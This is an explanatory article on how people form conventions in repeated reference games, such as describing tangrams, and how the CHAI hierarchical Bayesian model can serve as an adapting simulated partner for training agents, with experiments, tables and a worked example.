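# Simulated human partners that adapt and form conventions over repeated rounds

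## What do people do over repeated rounds that a fixed simulated partner does not?

A repeated reference game is an experiment in which one person, the speaker, describes the same pictures several times so that another, the listener, can pick them out. The pictures are usually abstract figures with no common name. The psychologists Krauss and Weinheimer, who ran early versions of the game in the 1960s, noticed that the descriptions get shorter. A speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and a few repetitions later use only "martini", and the listener would still choose the right figure. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) note in their review of this research, *From partners to populations*, that someone who overheard only the short version would often not understand it.

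By then "martini" is a convention between these two people. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it lasts because each partner expects the other to follow it. "Wire stand" could have worked too. A round is one play of the task with the same partner, which in the games described below means going once through the whole set of figures.

Developers who build agents to work with people, such as household robots, have to account for this behaviour. Training an agent usually takes far more practice than volunteers can supply, so developers often train or test it with a simulated partner, a program that plays the human's part. Most simulated partners are fixed partners, whose strategy does not change from round to round in response to the agent. A fixed partner acting as the speaker would use the same eight words for the martini figure in the sixth round as in the first.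 An adapting partner has a learning rule, a procedure that determines its next choice from what happened in earlier rounds.

### Fixed and adapting partners in a matching game

Stanford AI Lab describes a friendly version of rock-paper-scissors in which two friends win by throwing the same hand but cannot talk beforehand. All three matches are equally good, so on the first attempt neither friend has a reason to prefer one hand. Over repeated rounds, they find a match by trial and error and stay with it, and it becomes their convention.

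Suppose one of the friends is a program that throws rock half the time, paper 30 per cent of the time and scissors 20 per cent of the time, whatever has happened so far. The best response to a partner's strategy is the one that earns the most against it. Here the best response is to throw paper every time, which wins half the rounds on average. The other player cannot do better than that, however long they play.

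A program that uses fictitious play, by contrast, follows a learning rule that best-responds to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. In this game, it counts the agent's throws and throws the most frequent one. An agent that throws paper every round will match it from the second round on. Each of the agent's throws therefore affects both the result of the current round and what the program throws later. A fixed partner's later throws don't depend on the agent's, so an agent trained only with fixed partners gets no practice in handling its effect on a partner's later choices.

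If both players use fictitious play, they may need longer to match. Suppose one opens with rock and the other with paper. In round two, each switches to the hand the other just played, so they miss again. Each has now seen the other play rock once and paper once. If both break ties at random, they have an even chance of matching in round three. If they miss, they will also miss in round four, and their next chance to match is in round five.

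A partner can adapt even if its program never changes. The fictitious-play program runs the same code in every round, but its next throw depends on the tally, which depends on the history. Similarly, a neural network with weights frozen after training can behave differently in round six because of what the agent did in round two, if its input includes a record of earlier rounds. A partner's strategy can be written as π(*a* | *s*, *h*), the probability that it takes action *a* given the current situation *s* and the record *h* of earlier rounds. The partner is fixed if π is the same whatever *h* contains. Otherwise it adapts, and its learning rule is the way π depends on *h*, whether or not that rule itself ever changes.

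A partner can therefore vary without adapting. The program that throws rock half the time varies from round to round, but nothing the agent does will change its odds. A simulated speaker is also fixed in this sense if it drops one word from its description every round on a schedule, or if it answers the listener's questions within a round and then forgets them. Terminology in the wider literature is looser. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably.

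### How messages get shorter

In the classic experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, tested eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with the same twelve tangrams, figures made by arranging the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. The speaker's figures were in a target order, and the listener had to put a scrambled set into that order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and the six rounds took about 25 minutes.

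In round one, one speaker described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By round three it was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from round four on it was "the ice skater". Averaged over all pairs and figures, speakers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Listeners asked for more description on 36 per cent of the placements in the first round and 3 per cent in the last. The pairs lost almost no accuracy by doing this, with an error rate of 2 per cent over the whole experiment.

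The same two psychologists later had speakers play six rounds with one listener and then six more with another. The table gives the averages from *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) for the eight groups in which the second listener knew nothing about the first conversation.

| Round with this listener | Words per figure, first listener | Seconds per round, first listener | Words per figure, second listener | Seconds per round, second listener |
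|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.7 | 304 | 30.4 | 196 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 131 | 18.1 | 116 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 83 | 13.4 | 78 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 67 | 8.2 | 45 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 49 | 7.8 | 55 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 48 | 6.7 | 40 |

With the first listener, two thirds of the total drop in word count comes between rounds one and two, and the count falls more slowly after that. The error rate across all conditions in this study was 2.3 per cent.

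Eight pairs is a small sample, and transcribing speech by hand is slow. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, moved the task online and released an open corpus of more than 15,000 messages. Pairs of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played through a chat box, with the same twelve tangrams and six rounds as before. The corpus has 56 complete games in the classic format, where the listener rearranges the whole set. It has another 83 in a stricter format, where the speaker sees one target at a time, the listener clicks on a figure, and both then learn whether the click was right. The analysis uses these 83 games.

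Descriptions got shorter here too, though people typed fewer words overall than the Stanford students had spoken. In the first round, listeners chose wrongly on 20 per cent of the targets where they had written something back and 23 per cent of those where they had not, a difference well within chance. By the last round, most pairs made almost no errors. These results exclude eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. The spoken experiments probably missed these early errors because their listeners could keep asking until they were sure, and because someone arranging a full set can work out the last few figures by elimination. An adapting partner for a typed task should therefore make errors at first, at about the rate people do.

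### Why practice alone does not explain the shortening

Practice alone does not seem to explain why speakers get briefer over repeated rounds, so a simulated speaker that shortens its descriptions on a fixed schedule would probably be a poor copy of a person. In an earlier experiment that Hawkins and colleagues recount, people repeatedly described the same figures for a hypothetical partner who would see the descriptions later. Without any interaction, their descriptions did not get shorter, and some grew longer.

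Speakers seem to need evidence that the listener has understood, though there is some disagreement over what form it must take. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs summarise the 1964 result as showing that speakers shortened their phrases only if listeners could speak in return. In the 2021 review's looser reading of the 1966 follow-up, speakers whose listeners could not speak still shortened their descriptions when a signal indicated that the listeners' choices were correct, and kept to longer ones when it indicated repeated errors.

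The online corpus fits the looser reading. Three quarters of listeners sent at least one message during the first round, but only 4 per cent did in the last. Speakers relied on listeners' clicks instead. When a listener had picked the right figure, the speaker shortened the description of that figure more in the next round than after a wrong pick. Hawkins and colleagues found no such effect on the very next description, which was of a different figure, so an error did not simply make speakers wordier for a while. Speakers were in effect tracking what the listener had understood about each figure.

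As speakers in the corpus shortened their descriptions, they tended to drop whole phrases at once, such as "with arms in front". Deleting words at random at each repetition would also shorten descriptions plausibly, and some earlier simulations of convention formation used a similar rule, but the dropped words would be more scattered. The researchers measured how far apart the dropped words were by counting the links between them in the sentence's grammatical structure. The average distance was 2.77 links, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 in simulations of random deletion, a small but reliable difference. Speakers also kept more of their nouns than other kinds of words. Between the first and last rounds, they used 59 per cent fewer nouns, compared with 94 per cent fewer pronouns and 91 per cent fewer articles and similar words.

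### Stable wording within a pair, different wording between pairs

A convention has to stay stable once a pair has found it. To measure this stability in the corpus, Hawkins and colleagues used a standard language-processing tool to turn the content words of each description into a list of 300 numbers. The tool gives similar lists to words with similar meanings, so they could compute how close any two descriptions were in meaning. Within a pair, successive descriptions of the same figure grew more similar over the rounds.

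Descriptions from different pairs, by contrast, became less alike over the rounds. First descriptions of the same figure overlapped a good deal because people mentioned several features. Each pair then narrowed its description to one feature, and different pairs kept different ones. For example, a speaker who began with "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" ended with "choir singer". For one figure, several pairs each settled on "ghost", "flying" and "angel", while many others settled on names no other pair used.

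The shortening of descriptions does not by itself explain why pairs seem to drift apart. It could have, because long descriptions average many words together and may look alike for that reason alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled each speaker's words among the twelve figures, which kept the lengths but destroyed the meanings. Real descriptions from different pairs were more alike than the shuffled ones in all six rounds, although the margin was thin in the first round (a similarity of 0.774 against at most 0.764).

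It is still unclear why different pairs settle on different names for the same figure. Each speaker may arrive with a favourite name and hold it back until the listener seems ready for it. Or speakers may start out unsure, try something more or less at random, and keep what works. The corpus rules out only the idea that everybody shares the same strong preference. If the first explanation is right, a developer has to give each simulated person different preferences at the outset, whereas under the second, identical programs would come to use different names through chance and feedback.

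### What the other figures do to the choice of name

Which words people keep using over repeated rounds depends partly on how well the words distinguish one figure from the others in the set. "Rabbit" may fit only one tangram out of twelve, while "the" appears in descriptions of nearly all of them. For every word in a speaker's first-round descriptions, Hawkins and colleagues counted how many of the twelve figures the speaker had used it for. Words used for fewer figures were more likely to survive. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use in the last round 24 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers broke ties, compared with 2.5 to 6.6 per cent for a word drawn at random from the description.

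The first description only partly determines the final one, though. Of the words that speakers used in the final round, 57 per cent had appeared in their first description of that figure. Some of the later words were near-synonyms, such as "leg" for "foot", and some were new ideas, such as "portrait", which one pair did not come up with until round three. Sometimes the listener supplied the name.

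Context also matters less once partners have settled on a name. In the 1986 experiment, the speaker worked through the twelve positions in order, so fewer figures remained at each step and a shorter description was enough. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position in round one, but by only 0.4 in round six, when speakers had a name for each figure and used it whether eleven other figures remained or none. Later work reviewed in the corpus study finds that people keep a name they have established with a partner even after the surrounding set of objects has changed.

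### What happens when the partner changes

The 1992 experiment shows whom a convention belongs to. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark ran 32 groups of three students. In each group, the speaker played six rounds with one listener and then six with another, always with the same figures. The groups differed in what the second listener did during the first six rounds. Some sat silently beside the speaker, where they could see the figures. Some watched and listened over a video link from the next room, with the speaker's knowledge. Others sat behind the speaker in the same room, where they could hear but not see the figures. The rest did an unrelated task elsewhere.

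| Second listener's place during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with first listener | Words per figure, first round with second listener |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the speaker | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watching by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the room, figures out of sight | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |

With a new listener who had not been present for the earlier rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions. They also used more indefinite phrases that introduce something new, such as "someone who looks like...". These made up 1 per cent of their opening phrases in the last round with the first listener and 57 per cent with the second. The speakers already had short names for the figures and could have said at the start that they would call one "the stair climber" from now on, but nobody does this in the transcripts. Their earlier practice shortened their descriptions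 by about ten words per figure in the first round with the new listener and by almost nothing after that.

The rows for the video watchers and the people beside the speaker are harder to explain. Both kinds of listener had seen the figures and heard every word, and the speaker knew this. Yet speakers used more words and fewer definite phrases like "the stair climber" with the video watchers than with the people beside them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that people trust shared knowledge more when the other person took part in building it, even silently. This is a fairly fine distinction to draw from eight groups per condition, and the difference in words was just short of statistical significance, though the differences in time and phrasing were significant. The video condition also used students from a different university, although the groups had performed alike up to the swap. The contrast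 between a complete stranger and someone who had sat at the table does not depend on the video results.

People could not learn a community's conventions if they started over with every new partner, so Hawkins and colleagues extended the design to several partners. They put 92 online participants into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members in turn, for four rounds each, using a set of four tangrams, and a coloured avatar identified the current partner. Messages shortened with each partner and lengthened again at each change, as in the 1992 study. But the first description people gave to a new partner was shorter with the second partner than with the first, and shorter again with the third. Over the three games, group members who were not playing together at the time also came to use more similar wording. Hawkins and colleagues explain this partial carry-over with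 a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a person learns about each partner and the whole community at once.

An older experiment with a drawing game had similar results. In each community of eight, every person played with the other seven in turn. The first few times they changed partners, players went back to elaborate drawings, but later they began to open with the simplified ones. The experiment had only four communities, so the larger study was worth doing.

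### Behaviours that an adapting partner should reproduce

These experiments suggest six behaviours to look for in a simulated speaker. Each is easy to fake or miss in a different way, so the table lists a check for each behaviour and a simple program that would fail that check.

| Behaviour | Check | A simple program that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter messages | Length falls steeply after round one, and falls less for a figure the listener got wrong | A speaker that drops words on a schedule |
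| Stable wording | Successive descriptions of a figure grow more alike | A speaker that picks a new short name every round |
| Differences between pairs | Separate games end with different names for the same figure | A speaker with one built-in name per figure |
| Sensitivity to context | Words that fit only one figure in the set tend to survive | A speaker that keeps a random word from its first description |
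| Return to long descriptions with a stranger | Length jumps at a change of partner | A speaker with a single memory for all partners |
| Partial carry-over | The first description to a third partner is shorter than the first description to the first | A speaker that starts from nothing with each partner |

A fixed partner that ignores every earlier round fails the first check. It also fails the fifth and sixth, because nothing makes its messages change length when the listener changes. It may pass the second trivially, by never changing its wording. Researchers report the length curve most often, but it is probably the weakest test when used alone, because the speaker on a schedule can match it exactly while ignoring the listener.

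The numbers behind these checks may not hold in settings far from the ones they came from. The figure of forty words per tangram comes from American students speaking aloud, and typed descriptions of the same tangrams are shorter. In the 1992 study, speakers who were quick with their first listener tended to be quick with their second (a correlation of 0.42), so a realistic population of simulated speakers would include both terse and long-winded ones. Nearly all of the detailed measurements are of speakers. Less is known about how listeners change over the rounds, except that they ask fewer questions and make fewer mistakes, yet an agent that has to do the talking needs a simulated listener.

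Tangrams also lend themselves to names, since each is a distinct object. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that people who had to describe events, or objects that differ along a few clear dimensions, would instead settle on small systems of combinable words. A good convention also doesn't always shorten the message. In a reference game the speaker has one thing to convey, so any gain in efficiency shows up as fewer words. Where speakers can choose how much to convey, they may instead say more in the same number of words, and a check on message length would miss the adaptation.

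## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model turn repeated rounds into a convention?

A single learning rule can produce most of the behaviours in the last table. Hawkins and colleagues present this rule in *From partners to populations* as a model called CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference). A CHAI speaker starts out unsure of its partner's lexicon, which maps words to the objects they can refer to and may differ between people. It gives every possible lexicon a probability and revises these probabilities each time the partner picks an object. Its first descriptions are long because several words are less likely to mislead than one. They get shorter as the speaker becomes more certain of the lexicon.

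The model is Bayesian because the speaker multiplies the old probability of each lexicon by the chance that a partner with that lexicon would have done what this partner just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is hierarchical because the speaker updates two sets of probabilities this way, one for the current partner and one for people in general. The second set changes more slowly because one partner provides little evidence about people in general.

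### What the speaker and the listener compute

CHAI extends the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers choose their words by imagining how a listener would take them. Consider first a speaker who knows the listener's lexicon. The utility of a message to this speaker is

U(u; o, φ) = (1 − w) · log L₀(o | u, φ) − w · c(u)

where u is the message, o is the object the speaker has in mind and φ is the lexicon. L₀(o | u, φ) is the probability that an imagined listener, who takes words literally, picks o on hearing u. If the message fits only one object, this listener picks it, and if it fits two, the listener tosses a coin. The cost c(u) is the number of words, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much brevity counts against informativeness. The logarithm makes misunderstandings expensive. A message that is sure to work scores 0 for informativeness, one with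 an even chance scores −0.69, and one with a 1-in-20 chance scores −3.0.

A CHAI speaker doesn't know φ, so it averages the utility over all the lexicons it considers possible:

S(u | o) ∝ exp{ αₛ · Σ P(φ) · U(u; o, φ) }

S(u | o) is the probability of sending message u for object o, P(φ) is the current probability of lexicon φ, and the sum Σ runs over all lexicons. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program computes the right-hand side for every available message and divides each result by the total. The number αₛ sets how strongly the speaker favors the best message. When αₛ is zero, the speaker chooses at random, and at very high values the speaker always sends the message with the highest average utility.

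The listener reasons about the speaker in a similar way:

L(o | u) ∝ exp{ αₗ · Σ P(φ) · log S₁(u | o, φ) }

L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o after hearing u. αₗ has the same role for the listener as αₛ has for the speaker, and P(φ) now stands for the listener's own probabilities. S₁(u | o, φ), the probability that a speaker who knew the lexicon φ would say u for o, is proportional to exp{αₛ · U(u; o, φ)}.

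### How the probabilities change

At the end of each turn, both players see which object the speaker meant and which one the listener picked. Let Dₖ be the record of all turns with partner k, and φₖ that partner's lexicon. The update, or posterior, is

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

Θ describes how common each meaning of each word is in the community. P(Θ) is the prior probability of a given community, P(φₖ | Θ) is the chance of meeting someone with lexicon φₖ in it, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) measures how well that lexicon predicts the record. Summing the results over every possible Θ gives the probabilities of the current partner's possible lexicons, which go back into the speaker and listener formulas. Summing them over the partners' lexicons gives the player's view of people in general, which the player uses in a game with a stranger.

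The speaker and listener evaluate past rounds differently. The speaker uses L₀, the chance that a listener with lexicon φ would have picked the object the partner picked. The listener uses S₁, the chance that a speaker with lexicon φ would have chosen the partner's message for the object that turned out to be the target. Both get evidence for the same meaning after a correct pick, but for conflicting meanings after an error. For example, if the speaker says a word for the circle and the listener picks the square, the speaker has evidence that the word means "square" to this partner, while the listener has evidence that it means "circle".

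Early misunderstandings like this could cause trouble for a long time, so the model also gives older observations less weight. The paper's formula multiplies the probability of each observation by β^τ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and τ is the number of turns since the observation. Taken literally, this would have no effect, because the factor is the same for every lexicon and cancels out in the rescaling. A reimplementation should presumably raise each observation's probability to the power β^τ instead, which does weaken old evidence. The weights then add up to at most 1/(1 − β), so with β at 0.8, the value in most of the published simulations, the player never has more than five turns' worth of evidence.

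### Three rounds with two words

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how the formulas lead to a shorter message. There are two objects, a circle and a square, and two words, "bim" and "tog". The speaker can send either word alone or the long message "bim tog". In every round, the speaker has to get the listener to pick the circle.

At the start, the speaker independently gives each word a 60 per cent chance of meaning the circle to this listener and a 40 per cent chance of meaning the square. Listeners sometimes slip, so they pick the circle 95 per cent of the time when a word means the circle to them, and 5 per cent of the time when it means the square. If both words have the same meaning, the long message works as well or as badly as either word alone. If they contradict each other, the listener guesses. Each word has a cost of 1, w is 0.2, αₛ is 8, and nothing is forgotten.

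In round one, the informativeness of "bim" alone is 0.6 × log 0.95 + 0.4 × log 0.05, or −1.23. For the long message, it is 0.36 × log 0.95 + 0.16 × log 0.05 + 0.48 × log 0.5, or −0.83. With the model's cost term included, the utilities are −1.18 for a short word and −1.06 for the long message. The long message is better because it misleads the listener only if both words mean the square. If the words disagree, the listener has to guess, which reduces informativeness far less than being misled.

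Suppose the speaker sends "bim tog" and the listener picks the circle. The speaker multiplies the chance that both words mean the circle (0.36) by 0.95, the chance that both mean the square (0.16) by 0.05, and the chance that they mean different shapes (0.48) by 0.5. After rescaling, these chances are 58, 1 and 41 per cent. The chance that "bim" means the circle is 58 per cent plus half of 41 per cent, or about 78 per cent. The rest of the table assumes that the speaker sends the long message again in round two and the listener is right again.

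| Round | Chance that a given short word means the circle | Utility of a short word | Utility of the long message | Chance of sending the long message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.18 | −1.06 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.75 | −0.68 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.56 | −0.58 | 0.30 |

In round three, a short word scores higher than the long message for the first time. The long message is still more informative (−0.23 against −0.45), but no longer by enough to outweigh the penalty for its second word. "Bim" and "tog" are equally good, and the speaker sends each with a probability of 35 per cent.

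Suppose the speaker happens to send "bim" and the listener picks the circle. The probability that "bim" means the circle rises to 99 per cent, while for "tog" it stays at about 85 per cent. In round four, the speaker has an 84 per cent chance of sending "bim", a 10 per cent chance of sending the long message and a 5 per cent chance of sending "tog". The pair now has a convention, and which word it uses was a matter of chance.

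If the listener had picked the square in round one, the chance of the long message in round two would have risen to 69 per cent. Speakers in the online corpus also tended towards longer messages after errors.

### Simulated pairs

Hawkins and colleagues first simulated 1,000 pairs playing a game like this one, but with only one-word messages and no initial preference for either meaning. Each pair played 15 rounds of two turns and swapped roles after every round. Accuracy rose over the rounds. If the listener's first pick was right, the pair quickly settled on the meaning it suggested; otherwise, the convention depended on later choices.

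These pairs all began with identical settings but ended with different lexicons, so chance and feedback are enough to make pairs differ. This was the second of the two explanations left open by the tangram corpus, though the simulation can't show that people work this way.

The simulated players also learned about words nobody had used. If a speaker calls the circle "tog", a listener who assumes the speaker is trying to be clear can infer that "bim" probably doesn't mean the circle. As a result, one success often settled the meaning of both words.

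A second simulation let the speaker join two words into a longer message. Each of the four words had a 55 per cent chance of meaning one object and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the other. The average message length fell from about 1.5 words in the first round to about 1 in the last. In the run that the paper follows step by step, w is 0.24 and the speaker first sends a single word on the fifth turn.

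Simpler learning rules have trouble explaining why descriptions get shorter, because a speaker that repeats whatever worked last time has no reason to shorten a long description. Earlier modellers who wanted shortening had to add it by hand, as with the random deletion mentioned above. These rules also don't explain why anyone would open with a long description. In CHAI, both the long opening and the later shortening come from the same trade-off between informativeness and brevity.

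### Carrying experience over to a stranger

A player that moves to a new partner has to decide how much of the old partner's lexicon to expect. Statisticians use the term pooling for combining evidence from different sources. With full pooling, a player keeps one lexicon for everybody and treats each new partner as a continuation of the last, while with no pooling it keeps a separate lexicon for each partner and starts from nothing every time. CHAI uses partial pooling, in which each partner has a separate lexicon but all the lexicons are samples from the same community.

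Suppose a word has two possible meanings that seem equally common at first, and the player has met n partners and is certain that the word meant "circle" to all of them. Under partial pooling, the chance that it means "circle" to the next partner is (λ/2 + n) / (λ + n), where λ is the weight of the player's initial view of the community, measured in partners' worth of evidence. The published simulations set λ to 2 but add another layer of uncertainty about which meanings are typical, so the figures below are again illustrative.

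| Chance that the word means "circle" to the next partner | No earlier partner | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.50 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Partial pooling, λ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Partial pooling, λ = 20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| No pooling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To see how pooling affects conversation, Hawkins and colleagues simulated 48 communities of four for each kind of pooling. Everyone played four rounds with each of the other three members. With full pooling, speakers didn't go back to long messages when they changed partners. They also kept using words that the new partner did not share, and the overlap between current partners' words dropped from 99 to 85 per cent when partners changed. With no pooling, each game with a new partner opened with a message about as long as the one that opened the first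 game, and players who were not currently paired shared no more words than expected by chance.

Only partial pooling produced both the return to longer messages and the gradual shortening of the first message to each new partner. Players across the community also came to use the same words without losing agreement with their current partner. To check that these results didn't depend on a lucky choice of settings, the researchers repeated the comparison over a large grid of them. Full pooling failed to produce the return to longer messages at nearly all settings, and the model without pooling failed to produce the carry-over from one partner to the next. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found similar carry-over in a simulation where each new partner was new to the task.

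Message lengths in the 23 online groups described earlier followed the partial-pooling pattern. Full pooling also predicts that agreement within pairs will drop when people first change partners. Hawkins and colleagues found no significant drop (p = 0.51), but this is weaker evidence than the message lengths because 23 groups might be too few to reveal a small drop.

Practice is a more serious rival explanation. People who treated every partner separately would also write shorter first descriptions to each new partner if they were getting better at describing tangrams. The researchers' best evidence against this is that wording converged within each group while different groups converged on different words, which practice alone would not produce. Their measure of convergence was rather generous, since it counted two descriptions as matching if they shared any content word, but they report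 similar results with stricter measures.

In *Respect the code*, Hawkins, Liu and colleagues extend the hierarchical model to social groups and report that speakers expect a new convention to carry over to other members of the same group but not to outsiders. The developer of a simulated partner that plays with several agents therefore has to decide whether the partner treats them as one group. It is unclear whether people would put an AI agent in the same group as their human partners, and the tangram experiments didn't test this because all of their players were human.

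### How the surrounding objects shape the lexicon

A speaker who has to tell a light blue square from a dark blue one needs a more specific word than a speaker who only has to tell blue squares from red ones. In CHAI, the listener accounts for this by reasoning about the speaker's choice of word. If the speaker uses a word for the light blue square while the dark one is also in view, the listener infers that the word probably doesn't cover both, because a word that did wouldn't distinguish them.

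To test this, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 278 people to play in pairs with made-up two-syllable words such as "niwa". Each pair had sixteen words and eight objects, and the players alternated sending one word at a time over 96 turns. In the fine condition, an object very similar to the target was always in view. In the coarse condition, it never was, and a third condition mixed the two. After the game, the players reported which objects they thought each word could refer to. In all, 127 pairs finished.

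| | Fine | Mixed | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words people used per block of 16 turns | 8.3 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Words that people said covered two objects | 0.04 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| Different words simulated players used per block | 6.5 | – | 4.7 |
| Simulated players' words with a single-object meaning | 79% | – | 9% |

The most common human lexicon in the fine condition had eight words for eight objects. In the coarse condition, it had four words, one each for red, blue, striped and spotted. The simulated players had only four objects and eight words, so their word counts are not directly comparable with the human ones, but their lexicons also had more words in the fine condition than in the coarse one.

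The simulation matches people less closely in the details. People in the fine and mixed conditions took longer to coordinate than the simulated players did. People also started with many different words and, in the coarse condition, gradually dropped some of them. The researchers first tried two starting assumptions about lexicons, and neither reproduced this. A third did better, but they chose it after seeing the data.

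### Running the model as a simulated partner

In the published simulations, both players run CHAI. To give an agent a simulated partner, a developer can replace one of the two players with the agent. The remaining CHAI player needs only the agent's messages or picks and the correct answer after each turn, so the agent can be any kind of program.

1. **Draw a person.** Choose values for αₛ, αₗ, w, β and λ, and starting probabilities for the meaning of each word. The published simulations start everybody alike, but drawing different starting probabilities for each simulated person would give a more varied population.
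2. **Sample an action.** If the partner is the speaker, draw a message from S. If it is the listener, draw an object from L. Always taking the likeliest option would remove much of the chance variation that lets similar partners end up with different conventions.
3. **Observe the result.** Add the target, the message and the pick to the record for this agent.
4. **Update.** Recompute the probabilities from the whole record, with older turns counting for less, and go back to step 2.

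When the agent changes, the partner's memory should match the situation the developer wants to simulate. If the same person meets a different agent, the partner keeps its view of the community and starts a new record. If an earlier agent comes back, the partner resumes that agent's record. To simulate a new person, the program discards everything and returns to step 1.

Agents in training pose a problem because their strategy changes while the partner is learning about it. A developer could have the partner treat each new version of the agent as a stranger. If the simulation is meant to show a person using an agent that gets updated, it is better to keep the partner's record of past rounds and let β phase out the old evidence. In either case, the partner assumes that the agent is a cooperative speaker or listener with its own lexicon, and it will draw wrong conclusions if the agent behaves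 in some other way.

The settings give the partner a recognisable character:

| Character | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Starting probabilities near 0 or 1, and a high rate of slips | Each round changes its choice of words only a little |
| Wary of generalising | High λ | Learns a partner's words but expects little of them from a stranger |
| Quick and consistent | High αₛ and αₗ | Shortens sooner and rarely departs from the best message |
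| Terse | High w | Sends short messages from the start, even when they are risky |
| Forgetful | Low β | Lets the latest turn outweigh the shared history |
| Unable to forget | β near 1 | Learns fast at first, but early misunderstandings keep some pairs from full accuracy |

The rate of slips strongly affects how quickly a speaker changes its mind. Suppose a speaker is 95 per cent sure that "bim" means the square, then sees it work for the circle. With the 5 per cent slips of the worked example, that one success would make the speaker 50 per cent sure of each meaning. The published simulations assume that players choose at random 1 per cent of the time, so with two objects they slip 0.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the same success would make the speaker 91 per cent sure that "bim" means the circle. A partner with that setting will hardly look stubborn unless its starting probabilities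 are extreme.

Forgetting can also prevent a convention from forming. In the worked example with β at 0.4, the speaker never has more than 1.67 turns' worth of evidence. As long as it keeps sending the long message, that message remains its best choice, and only a chance use of a short word can change this.

### Small vocabularies and average people

The update takes much more computation as the vocabulary grows. With two objects and four words that each mean one of them, there are 16 possible lexicons, and a program can check them all. With twelve tangrams and sixteen words, there are 12^16 possible lexicons, or about 180,000 trillion. Hawkins and colleagues checked every lexicon in their simulations of single pairs. For the communities and the context experiment, they switched to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that estimates the probabilities from a random sample of lexicons. Even then,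 they had to give the simulated players half as many words as the human players had.

CHAI's grammar is equally small. Its messages have at most two words, and a two-word message fits an object only if both words do. The model doesn't explain why people tend to keep nouns and drop their modifiers. It learns only from the listener's picks, whereas human listeners also ask questions, hesitate and propose names. Neural networks can replace the list of lexicons and handle ordinary language, as a later section describes, but they only approximate the Bayesian update.

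Hawkins and colleagues say they aimed to compare the general patterns that different models predict, not to match the human data exactly. They looked for ranges of settings that produce the right patterns, and the values they display vary between simulations, with αₛ set to 8 for pairs and 4 for communities. None of these values estimates how quickly a particular person learns or forgets. A developer could use them to produce plausible average curves, but would need to fit the model to individual games to know how much real people vary. The open tangram corpus would be a natural place to start.

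Literature searches found no study that trained an agent with CHAI as its partner, so it is unknown whether such training would help an agent work with real people. The closest studies use other partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with learned policies that adapt, each able to follow one or more conventions. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model as the listener.

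*Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to CHAI and extends this kind of model to gestures and to names for whole structures. In its online study, 49 pairs of people rebuilt towers of blocks from typed instructions. Between the first and last of four repetitions, references to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per scene, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Simulated pairs also learned to refer to whole towers. Maeda and colleagues suggest that future agents could build on the model, but its simulated players have so far instructed only each other.

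### A naming game that people have played with an AI

People have played with an adapting Bayesian program in a different task, the Metropolis-Hastings naming game. Two players look at the same object, and one proposes a name for it. The other either accepts the name or keeps its current one. The probability of accepting is

r = min(1, P(c | θ, s′) / P(c | θ, s))

where s is the listener's current name for the object, s′ is the proposed name, c is the category in which the listener has privately put the object, and θ is what the listener has learned about which names go with which categories. A listener that follows this rule always accepts a name that fits its category at least as well as the old one. If the new name fits only a third as well, the listener accepts it one time in three. The players then update what they have learned and swap roles. The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings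 algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. If both players follow it, their names gradually come to reflect what the two of them have seen between them.

In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 69 people, who each played 20 rounds with a computer. The task was to sort ten pictures of notched circles into three categories. People saw the pictures in grey, with their brightness, angle and size, while the computer received only the colour values, so neither could sort them properly alone. The computer followed the acceptance rule with 26 people, accepted every proposal from another 20 and rejected every proposal from the remaining 23.

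The researchers then compared the computer's final names with those that a player who had seen everything would have chosen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The computer scored 0.77 with the acceptance rule, 0.72 when it always accepted and 0.47 when it always rejected. The first two scores do not differ significantly. The experiment shows that accepting the person's proposals helped the computer, but not that weighing each proposal worked better than always accepting them. Rejecting every proposal may also have annoyed people, as Okumura and colleagues acknowledge, which would exaggerate the other two programs' advantage.

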